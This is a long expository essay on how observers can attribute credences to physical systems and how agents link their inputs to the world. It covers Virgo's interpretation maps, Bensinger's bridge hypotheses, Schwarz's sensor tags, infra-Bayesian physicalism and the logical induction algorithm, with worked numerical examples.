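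Brains face a more serious difficulty. For a machine with finitely many states, the condition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Suppose any state can follow any other on any input, even if most of these transitions are extremely unlikely. The machine must give some input a positive probability. After that input it could be in any state, and the condition requires all these states to carry the same posterior beliefs. So the map must assign the same beliefs to every state, and the machine's beliefs never change. Taken literally, the condition implies that a little noise would stop a brain from having any beliefs that depend on its state. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning, which is presumably what brains do, but they leave those for later work.

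### A device that counts heads and tails

One of their examples is a device that watches a coin and records the number of heads, $h$, and the number of tails, $t$. It has no other states. (They start both counts at 1, but it's simpler here to start at 0.)

Let $\theta$ be the coin's probability of landing heads. The natural interpretation assigns the distribution Beta$(h+1, t+1)$ to state $(h,t)$. A Beta$(a,b)$ distribution has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. Conditioning on heads multiplies the density by $\theta$, which turns Beta$(a,b)$ into Beta$(a+1,b)$, and the device responds to heads by adding 1 to $h$. Tails works the same way, so the interpretation is consistent. State $(0,0)$ is assigned Beta$(1,1)$, under which every value of $\theta$ is equally likely.

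But the argument works just as well with other numbers in place of the 1s. If state $(h,t)$ means Beta$(h+10, t+10)$, heads still adds 1 to the first number and tails still adds 1 to the second. On this interpretation, the device starts out fairly confident that the coin is close to fair. After three heads and one tail, its credence in heads on the next toss is $4/6$, or about 0.67, on the first interpretation and $13/24$, or about 0.54, on the second, even though the mechanism is exactly the same.

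We can start with any prior $\pi(\theta)$ and assign to state $(h,t)$ the distribution proportional to $\pi(\theta)\,\theta^h(1-\theta)^t$. The device's workings fix how it responds to evidence about the coin, given that model, but they don't fix its prior. For instance, Virgo and colleagues describe an interpretation on which the only hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time. Each head then multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 3 and each tail divides them by 3, so only the difference between the counts matters. Any machine also has a trivial interpretation, on which it holds an opinion that no input changes.

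| Interpretation | Credence in heads before any toss | After 3 heads, 1 tail | After 300 heads, 100 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta$(h+1, t+1)$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Beta$(h+10, t+10)$ | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Bias is 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Trivial | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first three rows end up close together, so a Bayesian may reply that the disagreement hardly matters. But an observer who adds a million to each count instead of ten will still put the last figure at about 0.50. The bookie also can't wait for 400 tosses, because he has to settle the ticket at noon tomorrow.

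The consistency condition also doesn't settle what the beliefs are about. In the interpretation with two hypotheses, we can replace "the coin lands heads 75% of the time" with "the stock market is about to collapse". The device now treats heads as three times as likely if a collapse is coming as otherwise, and after three heads and one tail it is 90% confident that one is coming. This reading satisfies the condition just as well, even though the coin has nothing to do with the stock market. Virgo and colleagues leave open that a wider context could decide between interpretations. For example, a designer may have meant the device to study coins, or evolution may have selected an organism because it kept track of something. But then the credence depends on history as well as on the physical state.

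### Regulators and their models

Two papers from 2025 connect interpretation maps to the older idea that a system must contain a model of anything it controls.

Control theorists call one version of this the internal model principle. It concerns a controller that has to keep an apparatus in a target condition while an environment disturbs it. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the principle's assumptions. The controller must succeed from any starting point and, once it has succeeded, run without feedback. Its states then mirror those of the whole system, in the sense that a map from the system's states to the controller's states preserves how they change over time. To conclude that the controller mirrors the *environment*, we also need each state of the environment to correspond to exactly one state of the whole system,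 an assumption that Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify.

A heater can, for example, cancel the daily temperature cycle by running on a timer. If the timer is set correctly, we can interpret its position as a belief about the time of day. Baltieri and colleagues prove that an internal model in this sense always allows such an interpretation, but a rather limited one, in which the belief changes as the day goes on but is never affected by the input. They also note that such a model is a map in the designer's description of the two systems, not a part someone could find inside the controller.

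Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop most of these assumptions and use a simpler notion of belief. For each state of the agent, the observer specifies which environment states the agent regards as possible, without assigning them probabilities. An ordinary thermostat illustrates this.

Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater off at 21°C or above and on at 19°C or below, and otherwise leaves it alone. An observer decides that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room between 18°C and 22°C. We then look for a set of combinations of heater state and temperature that all meet this goal and lead only to other combinations in the set. One such set has the heater on at 19°C or 20°C and off at 20°C or 21°C. So we can interpret "on" as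 the belief that the room is at 19°C or 20°C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20°C or 21°C.

These beliefs change in a reasonable way. When the heater is on, the thermostat expects the next temperature to be 20°C or 21°C. If the sensor then reads 21°C, the thermostat switches to "off", whose set includes 21°C. If the sensor reads 20°C, the thermostat stays on and again believes that the room is at 19°C or 20°C. It loses the information that the room is not at 19°C, which this version of the consistency condition allows as long as the agent never rules out a possibility without reason.

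The theorem states that an agent can keep meeting its goal in a given environment if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about that environment, according to which it is always meeting the goal. More than one such interpretation may be possible. For the thermostat, we could also have chosen a larger set, with the heater on anywhere from 18°C to 21°C and off anywhere from 19°C to 22°C. "On" would then express a vaguer belief. Virgo and colleagues write that the choice of map "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself", and the observer also chooses the goal and the boundary between the agent and its environment. The interpretation can also be trivial. A doorstop does its job perfectly with only one state, so the observer can attribute only a single, unchanging belief to it.

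The theorem covers far more systems than the internal model principle does, but implies much less about each one. In particular, it gives no numerical values for credences. Someone who knows that the thermostat controls the temperature can work out which temperatures the thermostat has ruled out, but not whether it assigns a higher probability to 19°C than to 20°C.

### Doing without Bayes' rule

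The consistency condition for the counting device has Bayes' theorem built into it, so a radical probabilist can't use it to decide which physical states count as which credences. Virgo and colleagues suggest in their 2021 paper that non-Bayesian theories will probably have consistency conditions of their own, but it isn't obvious what condition a radical probabilist could use.

If we simply drop the rule, almost no constraint is left. We could assign each state of the counting device a random credence, strictly between 0 and 1, that it will rain tomorrow. No step from one state to the next would then raise a credence from zero, and radical probabilism permits nearly any single change of that kind. We could therefore call the device's states a sequence of beliefs about the weather without breaking any rule so far.

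The martingale condition is the natural replacement. It excludes some tables of credences, such as one in which confidence in rain rises after every toss, whatever the result. But it requires the present credence to equal the expected next credence, so the observer must also specify how likely the device thinks each next state is. Suppose the table gives 0.7 to the present state, 0.9 to the state after heads and 0.3 to the state after tails. If the device has credence 2/3 in heads, the average is $\frac{2}{3} \times 0.9 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.3 = 0.7$, and the condition holds. An observer who can choose these probabilities separately for every state can make the condition hold whenever the present credence lies between the two that may follow it. The constraint is stronger if the table covers many propositions, since the same credence in heads must satisfy the condition for all of them.

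Bayes' rule applies here too. By reflection, the device's present credence in rain given heads should be 0.9, so when it sees heads and moves to 0.9, it is conditioning on heads. The only difference from the earlier theory is that the relation between heads and rain may vary from state to state, whereas the Bayesian observer has to use one model throughout.

The kind of learning that makes radical probabilism interesting can happen without any input, as when a computer tests whether a large number is prime. The heater's timer also changes its belief without input, but only because the time of day has changed. Each of the computer's states leads to exactly one other, so if we average over the physically possible next states, the martingale condition doesn't let its credence change. The condition does allow a change from 0.5 to 0.95 if we interpret the computer as uncertain about which state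 it will reach next. But that uncertainty is a belief about its own future beliefs, and the computer may have no states that correspond to such a belief. The condition can therefore help an observer choose an interpretation only after the observer has interpreted part of the machine as holding beliefs about itself.

Behaviour looks more promising, because Ramsey's method doesn't involve updating. We could connect the counting device to a display that shows the price at which it will buy or sell a £1 ticket on heads. If the display shows 67p after three heads and one tail, we choose the first interpretation, and if it shows 54p, we choose the second. Daily readings would give $P_1, P_2, P_3$ and so on, however the device gets from one to the next, so Jeffrey would have no reason to object.

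Desires cause the same problem here as they did for the farmer. Suppose the display shows 67p, but an observer insists that the device's credences follow Beta$(h+10, t+10)$. In every state, this density is the original one multiplied by $\theta^9(1-\theta)^9$ and a constant. If the observer adds that the value of a pound to the device is proportional to $1/[\theta^9(1-\theta)^9]$, the factor cancels and both interpretations give the same prices. A pound would then be worth nearly 10,000 times as much to the device if the coin landed heads 90% of the time as it would if the coin were fair. Any sensible person would reject this reading on grounds of charity, because it gives the device such a bizarre desire, but no price on the display is evidence against it.

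Like any physical description, the display lets the bookie read off a number at noon but gives the agent no reason to trust that number in advance.

Much of what goes on in a brain is never displayed. When a state never affects a choice, an observer who follows Lewis has to ask what it would be reasonable to believe in that position. If the device is watching an ordinary coin from a bank, Beta$(h+10, t+10)$ is the more charitable interpretation, because most coins are nearly fair. If it is watching a drawing pin that may land point up or point down, Beta$(h+1, t+1)$ is the more charitable one. Two observers who disagree about how such objects behave could therefore inspect the same device, find the same two counts, and settle the same ticket at different prices, one at 54p and the other at 67p.

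## How could an agent learn how its inputs relate to the physical world?

An agent that wants to learn about the physical world starts from its own inputs, such as a patch of green, and has to work out which physical events they are. This is the opposite of the problem in the previous section, where observers started from a device's physical state and tried to work out its beliefs.

An agent can't learn how its inputs relate to the physical world from a physical theory alone. Suppose a shopper has a perfect theory of lamps, dyes and eyes, and calculates that a certain group of cells in their visual cortex will fire at noon. At noon they see green. This confirms the theory only if seeing green goes with activity in those cells. The theory covers only cells and light, so it can't predict what the shopper will see unless the shopper adds that link.

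*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013), which grew out of notes by Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls this mismatch a type error, like trying to compare a number with a word in a program. A bridge rule removes the mismatch by linking experiences to physical events. If the agent gives such a rule a probability and revises that probability given evidence, the rule is a bridge hypothesis.

### Cai and the tiles

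Bensinger imagines an agent called Cai that sees a series of colours and tries to predict the next ones. So far Cai has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile in a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, which change according to fixed laws. It also supposes that each group of four colours shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order, but not the corner tiles.

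Two of the hypotheses that fit everything Cai has seen are these:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| Laws | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with three further rules about tiles that turn black or white | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |
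| Grey tiles now | Top right corner | Both top corners |
| Next four colours | CYCM | CMCM |

Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge than B but a more complex world. The last row shows what each hypothesis predicts when its laws are run forward one step. The predictions differ, so Cai's next look to the west will rule out at least one hypothesis.

Neither the laws nor the bridge can pass or fail this test separately. Only a pair, made up of a world model $W$ and a bridge $B$, gives a probability to a series of inputs $s_1, \ldots, s_n$:

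$$P(s_1,\ldots,s_n \mid W,B) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid W)\,B(s_1 \mid w_1)\cdots B(s_n \mid w_n).$$

The sum runs over the possible histories $w = (w_1, \ldots, w_n)$ of the world, and $B(s|w_i)$ is the probability of input $s$ when the world is in state $w_i$. Cai's laws and bridges are deterministic, so with the grids above, A and B both give the sixteen colours probability 1. Any preference between them has to come from the prior.

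A simplicity prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions, typically by halving the probability for each extra bit. Suppose A needs 40 bits for its laws and 10 for its bridge, while B needs 15 and 25. B is then 10 bits shorter and $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as probable. But if we count each bridge bit double, A becomes 32 times as probable as B. Bensinger worries about how to weigh bridge bits against law bits, because nothing obvious determines it.

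He also describes two extremes. An agent that doesn't penalize complex bridges can believe that the universe is a single apricot and that each of the apricot's atoms has a separate bridge to some elaborate experience. If the agent must instead use the simplest possible bridge, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

Even a good exchange rate leaves some questions open, such as whether Cai has east and west the right way round. The laws in A and B are the same in every direction, so Cai could swap east and west in both its picture of the grid and the bridge, and the mirrored pair would be about as simple as the original. Cai could not use any future colour to tell the two pairs apart, because evidence tests a bridge only together with the picture of the world it leads to.

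The designers could spare Cai this work by giving it a bridge that it never questions. Bensinger objects that the designers aren't certain how a machine's perceptions arise from its physics, so they shouldn't make the machine certain either, especially if its hardware is likely to change. Suppose a machine examines its own transistors under a microscope and finds that each has a positive or negative voltage. It still has to work out whether positive voltage corresponds to the 1s or the 0s it finds by introspection.

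### Agents that live outside their own world

Bensinger criticizes a standard way of modelling ideal learners, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff. A Solomonoff learner predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it and giving more weight to shorter programs. In the usual picture, the agent and its environment are two separate machines that pass symbols back and forth. Bensinger calls such an agent Cartesian, after Descartes, who thought a mind could exist without a body.

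A Cartesian agent models everything the environment does to it as an input. It cannot represent an anvil falling on its hardware and ending its inputs, so it would expect to go on seeing colours. It also cannot represent a pill that rewrites its memory without first appearing in its data.

The pill matters more for radical probabilism. An agent can distrust what it will believe under Christensen's flying drug only if it has the idea that something could change its beliefs without giving it evidence, and a Cartesian agent doesn't have that idea.

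A defender can reply that one of the programs a Solomonoff learner considers simulates the physical world and then reads off the pixels of the agent's camera. That program is both a world model and a bridge, and the learner will come to favour it if it predicts well. This reply is fair for ordinary inputs but works less well for the anvil, because an agent can't observe its own destruction and then revise its bridge. It has to work out beforehand, perhaps from what anvils do to similar machines, that some physical states come with no inputs.

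### A robot that knows no electrochemistry

Cai's colours simply appear, whereas Schwarz asks what a designer would have to build to give an agent usable inputs. His example is a robot that looks for mushrooms. It has a database that assigns probabilities to sentences such as "there is a mushroom to the left", and a visual sensor that turns light into patterns of electrical activity. A red cube in white light and a white cube in red light can cause the same pattern, so a signal narrows down the possibilities but doesn't determine which one is true.

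In the simplest design, each signal sets the probability of each condition to a fixed value, based on how often that condition holds when the signal occurs. This discards whatever the robot already knew, as does the rule that every dim glance sets the probability of green to 0.6.

A better design fixes the probability of each signal given each condition. Schwarz calls this a sensor model and writes it $\pi(S|E_i)$. The robot then uses Bayes' theorem:

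$$P_{\text{new}}(E_i) = \frac{\pi(S|E_i)\,P_{\text{old}}(E_i)}{\sum_j \pi(S|E_j)\,P_{\text{old}}(E_j)}.$$

If the robot is 90% confident that it is seeing a mushroom rather than a pale stone, and it gets a signal that is equally probable either way, it stays 90% confident. These signal probabilities come from a sensor model, which can't adapt if it is fixed and, say, the lens gets dirty. So Schwarz moves the model into the robot's database, where experience can revise it. The update then amounts to conditionalizing on the signal itself, which seems to require the robot to assign probabilities to electrochemical events in its own wires.

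Schwarz removes that requirement by adding new sentences to the database, which can be bare tags such as "A", "B" and "C". The designer wires the robot so that each signal $S$ makes it certain of one tag, $\rho(S)$, and the robot conditionalizes on that tag. The robot needs a probability for tag A given that there is a mushroom ahead, but it doesn't need to know which electrical pattern produces tag A, or even that there are electrical patterns.

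Suppose the robot looks at a cloth in dim light and gives red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each. It thinks the tag it is about to receive has a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if the cloth is red or blue. When the tag arrives, the probability of green rises to 1/2 and the others fall to 1/4 each. If the robot now expects to get the same tag from a second look, whatever the colour, the second look will barely change these probabilities. This is the right response to the repeated glance that caused trouble for Jeffrey conditioning.

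The agent also has to keep track of when it received each tag. Suppose a robot rolling towards a wall receives tag A, which indicates a distance of 5 metres, and then another tag that indicates 4. Before the second tag arrives, the robot's certainty about "tag A now" has to become certainty about "tag A a moment ago". Otherwise, it could wrongly conclude that the wall is at both distances or that the first signal was faulty.

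This design links signals to the world in two steps. The function $\rho$ maps signals to tags. The designer builds it into the wiring, and the robot has no beliefs about it. Someone who fits photoreceptors that produce different signals may need to change $\rho$ but can leave the database alone. The second link, between tags and the world, consists of the robot's own conditional probabilities, which it can revise. Cai's hypotheses concern this second link, since "a grey tile to the north looks cyan" is a claim about which tag to expect in a certain state of the world.

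Bensinger's objection to fixed bridges is that a fixed belief may be false, which doesn't count against $\rho$ because $\rho$ is a wire, not a belief. But if the wiring changes without anyone telling the robot, its old conditional probabilities will mislead it. It can recover only if it has some credence in hypotheses about faults in its own hardware.

The tags also don't guarantee sensible conclusions. With strange enough priors, a robot could take the tag it gets from red litmus paper as strong evidence that the paper is blue. Schwarz thinks there must be limits on reasonable priors beyond the laws of probability, but he doesn't decide where they come from. Cai's simplicity prior is one candidate.

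### Could a self-knowing agent drop the bridge?

Suppose the robot later learns electrochemistry and maps its own circuits completely. If the world is purely physical, then receiving tag A is an event in those circuits, and a full physical description already includes it. A bridge hypothesis may then seem necessary only until an agent understands itself.

Bensinger partly agrees. An agent can conclude that its experiences are identical to certain physical states, so the bridge needn't connect two kinds of thing. But he argues that any learner needs one process that supplies data and another that the data revise, and must represent the two differently because they do different jobs. Without a link between them, Cai would collect colours but learn nothing from them.

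Schwarz applies his model to Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. Mary knows that red things cause brain state X. In the model, state X will make her certain of a particular tag, but she can't work out from her physical knowledge which tag that is. When someone shows her an unlabelled red chip, she becomes certain of the tag but still can't tell that she is in state X. She has to learn the connection between the tag and the state.

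Bensinger's readers suggested two ways to avoid bridge hypotheses. One reader had developed a formalism in which the agent starts with an innate model of reality that already contains the bridging rules, and maps all its other hypotheses onto that model. The designer would then seem to have to supply those rules. Others pointed to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses in advance what it would do after every possible input. Bensinger said he didn't understand that theory well enough to judge whether it solves the problem. Even if it does, its agents never revise their hypotheses, so it can't explain how an agent should change its beliefs.

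### Deriving the bridge from what the universe computes

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) is a more ambitious proposal that keeps the link between physics and experience but tries to derive it. It starts from a problem with specifying this link, or bridge, separately. Describing how to find one particular camera in the universe and read its pixels probably takes more bits than describing the laws of physics. Under a simplicity prior, the agent's own location then looks like a huge coincidence. Before it has any data, the agent finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in space as that it is a robot, because a bridge to the dust takes about as many bits to describe.

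Separate bridges also make the agent's camera oddly important. Suppose we add to a good theory that the laws of physics will change if every pixel goes black. This addition is very short when written in terms of the agent's inputs, so the prior barely penalizes it. The agent will then be seriously unsure whether covering its camera with a towel would change the laws of physics. If we had to describe the same event in terms of particles, the addition would be enormously long and the worry would disappear.

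Kosoy and Appel's agent has beliefs about the state of the physical world and about what various programs output, and it allows for connections between the two. A program counts as running if the state of the world depends on its output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with 7 × 9. If nobody ever worked it out on a calculator or in their head, or laid out 63 things in seven rows of nine, and nothing else depended on the answer, then the universe wouldn't be running that calculation.

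The dependence can be partial. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent thinks that a lamp has a 0.9 chance of being lit if the output is 1 and a 0.2 chance if it is 0. These two distributions overlap by $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, which is the part of the lamp's behaviour that could be the same whatever the output. The agent can therefore give a probability of at most 0.3 to the possibility that the program isn't running. Kosoy and Appel call the general version of this calculation the bridge transform.

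The agent is a program that takes a history of inputs and returns an action. It sees green if the universe runs that program with green as its latest input. This lets a physical theory predict experiences, and the agent can apply the same test to any theory, whether its basic objects are particles or fields.

The test doesn't work with ordinary probabilities, because an agent with a single probability distribution would have to treat more or less every program as always running, as Kosoy explains in the discussion under *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Infra-Bayesianism replaces the single distribution with a set of them, and the agent prepares for the worst member of the set. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that infra-Bayesianism was meant for learners that can't assume their hypotheses include the true environment. An agent that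 is part of the world can never assume this, because it is too small to contain a full description of the world.

The main drawback is that the formalism restricts what such an agent can want. It implies a monotonicity principle, under which the agent can never consider it worse for the universe to run more programs. Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. For this agent, having both experiences must be at least as good as having either one, and having neither must be the worst case, even if the red room is a torture chamber. A selfish agent must therefore treat death as the worst possible outcome.

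The monotonicity principle arises because the bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look might always reveal the program running on some smaller scale. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* gives the example of an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain countless copies of the same torture. If one more copy makes hardly any difference to how bad things are, the agent will go ahead. A reply under that post argues that the problem comes from physicalism, which adds to infra-Bayesianism the assumption that anything might be running somewhere.

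A year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. The 2025 version removes the principle by keeping, roughly, only the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the evidence allows. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 but expected it to make learning harder for the agent, because adding detail to a theory would no longer always make its conclusions more precise.

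A more basic difficulty for Jeffrey's purposes is that the agent has to know which program it is. A designed machine might have access to its own code, but a person doesn't. To decide which program a brain is running, we would need an interpretation map, and several such maps fitted the device that counted heads and tails equally well.

### Where does a signal become an observation?

The examples of Cai's colours, the robot's tags, and the input to Kosoy and Appel's program all assume that there is a point at which a signal becomes an observation. Jeffrey denied that there is one. In Demski's dialogue, the Jeffrey character argues that if a perfectly certain observation occurred anywhere in the brain, the nerves carrying it onward would quickly turn it into one that is only 99% or 90% certain.

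The dogmatist gives an engineer's answer, that a machine can take its camera's output as given and its designer can deal with faults in later processing by running each computation on separate hardware and comparing the results. Jeffrey's character replies that this checking is then part of the machine's rationality, and could be more flexible. Each result could carry a degree of confidence that rises when another processor gets the same result, so the machine could repeat only the computations that matter most.

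The dogmatist can fairly reply that a camera delivers likelihood ratios only if someone builds it to, and that the camera is then where light becomes evidence. Jeffrey's character grants that there is still a boundary between light and evidence, but denies that the agent has to represent it through a special class of sensory propositions.

Tags answer part of Jeffrey's complaint. Like the shopper in the dim shop, the robot isn't certain of anything about photons or retinal cells. It is certain only of a tag, which can't turn out to be false because it isn't a claim about the world. Schwarz also allows the boundary to lie well inside the brain. Our visual system may settle on a single best guess about the scene, which may then serve as the signal. This would help explain why the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

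The noisy nerve is harder to deal with. If noise affects the signal before it sets a tag, the robot can allow for it by adjusting how probable it thinks each tag is in each situation. If a fault changes tag A to tag B afterwards, the robot is certain of B. The designer decides where to set the tags, and this determines which faults the robot can treat as sources of unreliable evidence and which ones damage its reasoning. Nobody made that choice for the brain, where there is noise at every stage. So the dogmatist seems to be right that a machine can have a definite boundary, but Jeffrey also seems to be right that we have no reason to expect one in ourselves.

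### Changing your mind with your eyes shut

Jeffrey's character also objects to treating observations as a special class because conclusions reached by thinking can change beliefs as much as anything seen. Some thinking can still be treated as an input. Bensinger includes introspective data, such as a machine's sense of how much memory it is using, among the things a bridge hypothesis can cover. A designer could also wire a tag to the result of a calculation.

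Suppose the robot has credence 0.1 that a large number is prime. It runs a rough test that every prime passes, but so does one in ten non-primes. If the number passes, conditionalizing on that result raises the robot's credence to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.09)$, or about 0.53. Standard probability theory wouldn't allow these intermediate credences, but Kosoy and Appel's agent treats the outputs of programs as open questions and can run some of the programs on its computer.

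But the robot could use the tag only because it already had an opinion about how reliable the test was. Someone who thinks through a new argument may realize that a familiar piece of evidence bears on a question in a new way. That realization changes their conditional credences, which are what the robot uses to relate tags to the world. We could add a tag for "I thought about it and became more confident", but to conditionalize on that tag, the robot would need to know in advance how reliable its own thinking is.

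The robot would still have this problem if it considered only mushrooms. Schwarz points out that exact conditionalization is often too hard to compute, and that a real system might estimate the answer by random sampling. Suppose the robot receives a single signal at noon. After a minute of sampling, it estimates the probability of a mushroom at 0.6, and after another minute, at 0.7. The bridge for inputs connects the signal to a tag, which hasn't changed since noon. The move from 0.6 to 0.7 might bring the robot closer to the right answer, or it might be due to a fault in the sampler. The bridge is the same in both cases, so the robot can't use it to tell which happened.

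## Does logical induction say where the updates come from?

When the mushroom robot moved from 0.6 to 0.7 after another minute of sampling, it couldn't tell whether its calculation had improved or gone wrong. Demski thinks an algorithm called logical induction handles changes like this, and that it answers the three complaints from the commenter on *Reflective Bayesianism*.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) designed the algorithm for reasoners that haven't worked out everything that follows from what they know. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π should have a credence of about 0.1 that it is a 7, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because arithmetic already determines the digit.

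### A market in sentences

Each day, the algorithm assigns each sentence in a mathematical language a credence between 0 and 1, which serves as the price in pounds of a ticket that pays £1 if the sentence is true.

A *deductive process* releases sentences over time and never retracts any. For example, on day $n$ it might list every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. The aim is to find good prices for sentences long before the process releases them.

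The other ingredient is a supply of *traders*. A trader is a program that writes an order to buy or sell tickets each day, and the size of the order can depend on that day's prices and all earlier ones. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to write its order for day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price changes by a tiny amount.

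A trader doesn't need to understand the sentences to profit from them. If a sentence costs 40p and its negation costs 50p, a trader can buy both for 90p and be sure of £1.

### One trader and an overconfident price

Suppose that each day a market gives credence 0.3 to a new sentence of the form "the $n$th digit of π is a 7". As far as anyone can tell, only about one digit in ten is a 7, so these prices are too high. A trader sells a ticket for 30p that pays £1 if the digit is a 7, waits for the deductive process to settle that digit, and then sells another. For every ten tickets it takes in £3 and pays out about £1. A run of 7s would cost it money for a while, but its profits can grow without limit while its total losses stay bounded.

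To prevent this, the algorithm works out how the trader would respond to each possible price before it sets one. Suppose the trader sells $p - 0.1$ tickets at any price $p$ above 0.1, and doesn't trade at lower prices. The algorithm uses the rule

$$\text{adjusted price} = p + \text{number of tickets the trader buys at } p,$$

where a sale counts as a negative purchase and the result can't go below 0 or above 1. At 0.3 the trader sells 0.2 tickets, so the rule gives 0.1. At 0.1 it sells nothing, so the rule gives 0.1 again. A price that the rule leaves unchanged is a fixed point. At a fixed point the trader either doesn't trade, sells for nothing, or pays £1 for a ticket that can't be worth more, so it can't make a profit. Because orders are continuous, a theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that there is a fixed point, even for many sentences at once.

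Every price below 0.1 is also a fixed point here, because this trader corrects only prices that are too high. If we add a second trader that overestimates how often 7s occur and buys $2(0.4 - p)$ tickets at any price $p$ below 0.4, the price settles at 0.3, where one trader sells 0.2 tickets and the other buys 0.2. But the buyer loses 6 pence nine times in ten and gains 14 pence the other time, an average loss of 4 pence per digit. The algorithm gives each trader a budget and shrinks its orders when the budget can't cover its worst possible loss. When the buyer's orders have shrunk to half their original size, the price is 0.25. At a tenth, it is 0.15, and it approaches 0.1 as the buyer runs out of money.

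The full algorithm does this with every efficiently computable trader. It lists the traders and considers the first $n$ on day $n$. It includes copies of each trader with budgets of £1, £2, £3 and so on, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to copies with larger budgets. It adds all their orders together and searches for prices at which the combined order can't gain more than $2^{-n}$ pounds, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so the total gain stays below £1 however long the market runs.

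This is enough to stop every trader on the list from making unlimited profits. If one of them could, its share of the combined order would make unlimited profits too. The budgets and weights keep the other traders' combined losses below £2, so the combined order would also make unlimited profits, which the prices prevent.

A credence can change overnight because another trader has joined, because the traders have had longer to compute, or because the deductive process has released new theorems. The theorems affect the prices only through the traders' budgets. Once the process has proved a sentence, a trader that sold tickets on it is certain to owe £1 for each and has less left to bet with, while a trader that bought them is certain to receive £1 for each. The algorithm doesn't conditionalize yesterday's prices on the new theorem. It follows a definite rule, but the new prices aren't available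 until it has done the calculation. Demski thought this kind of situation best motivated radical probabilism.

### Exploitation and guaranteed loss

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader's performance by valuing its cash and tickets under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with what the deductive process has released so far. A trader *exploits* a market if, across all days and assignments, these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

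This is a different test from a Dutch book, which guarantees a loss on a particular set of bets. The trader that sold tickets on the digits of π exploited the market even though it had no guaranteed profit on any ticket and lost 70p whenever the digit was a 7. If a market charges 50p for "1 + 1 = 2" every day for a year, and the right price after that, anyone who buys a ticket each day makes a certain profit of £182.50. But the profit stops after the year, so the market can still satisfy the criterion.

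Limiting the traders' computing time also removes an unreasonable feature of the traditional Dutch book. A traditional bookie can exploit an agent just by knowing a mathematical fact that the agent doesn't, so only an agent that knew all of mathematics would be safe.

### Credences about later credences

Because a computer can run the algorithm, the language of arithmetic includes sentences about its prices, such as "the price of X on day 200 is above 0.7". The inductor prices these sentences too, and its expected future credence is an average of those prices. For example, if it prices the claims that a later price will be above 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its expected later price is $(1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/4 = 0.7$. It uses $n$ thresholds on day $n$, so this approximation of the expected price improves over time.

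Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of the martingale condition for these expectations. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ be a series of sentences that a program can write down efficiently, and let $f(n)$ be some day after day $n$. Then

$$P_n(\phi_n) \approx E_n[P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)],$$

where $\approx$ means that the difference shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

The earlier Dutch book suggests why. Whenever today's price differs from the expected later price, a trader can do what the bookie did, using a bundle of tickets on the later price, and keep the difference apart from a small rounding error. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat the trade forever, so the inductor has to learn to close them.

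A second theorem concerns trust. Roughly, it states that

$$P_n(\phi_n \mid P_{f(n)}(\phi_n) > p) \gtrsim p,$$

where $\gtrsim$ allows a shortfall that shrinks to zero. If the inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence a credence above 0.95, its present credence on that supposition is at least about 0.95, even if it now thinks the sentence unlikely.

### A sentence about its own price

The second theorem is only roughly true as written, because some sentences refer to their own prices. Kurt Gödel's technique can be used to write a sentence $\chi$ that is true exactly when its price on day $n$ is below 0.5. At a price of 0.4, $\chi$ is true and each ticket is worth £1, so traders should buy. At 0.6, $\chi$ is false and they should sell. If a trader could buy at every price below 0.5 and sell at every other price, no price would be stable. Continuous traders can't switch abruptly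 from buying to selling, so their orders must shrink to zero in between, and a stable price exists.

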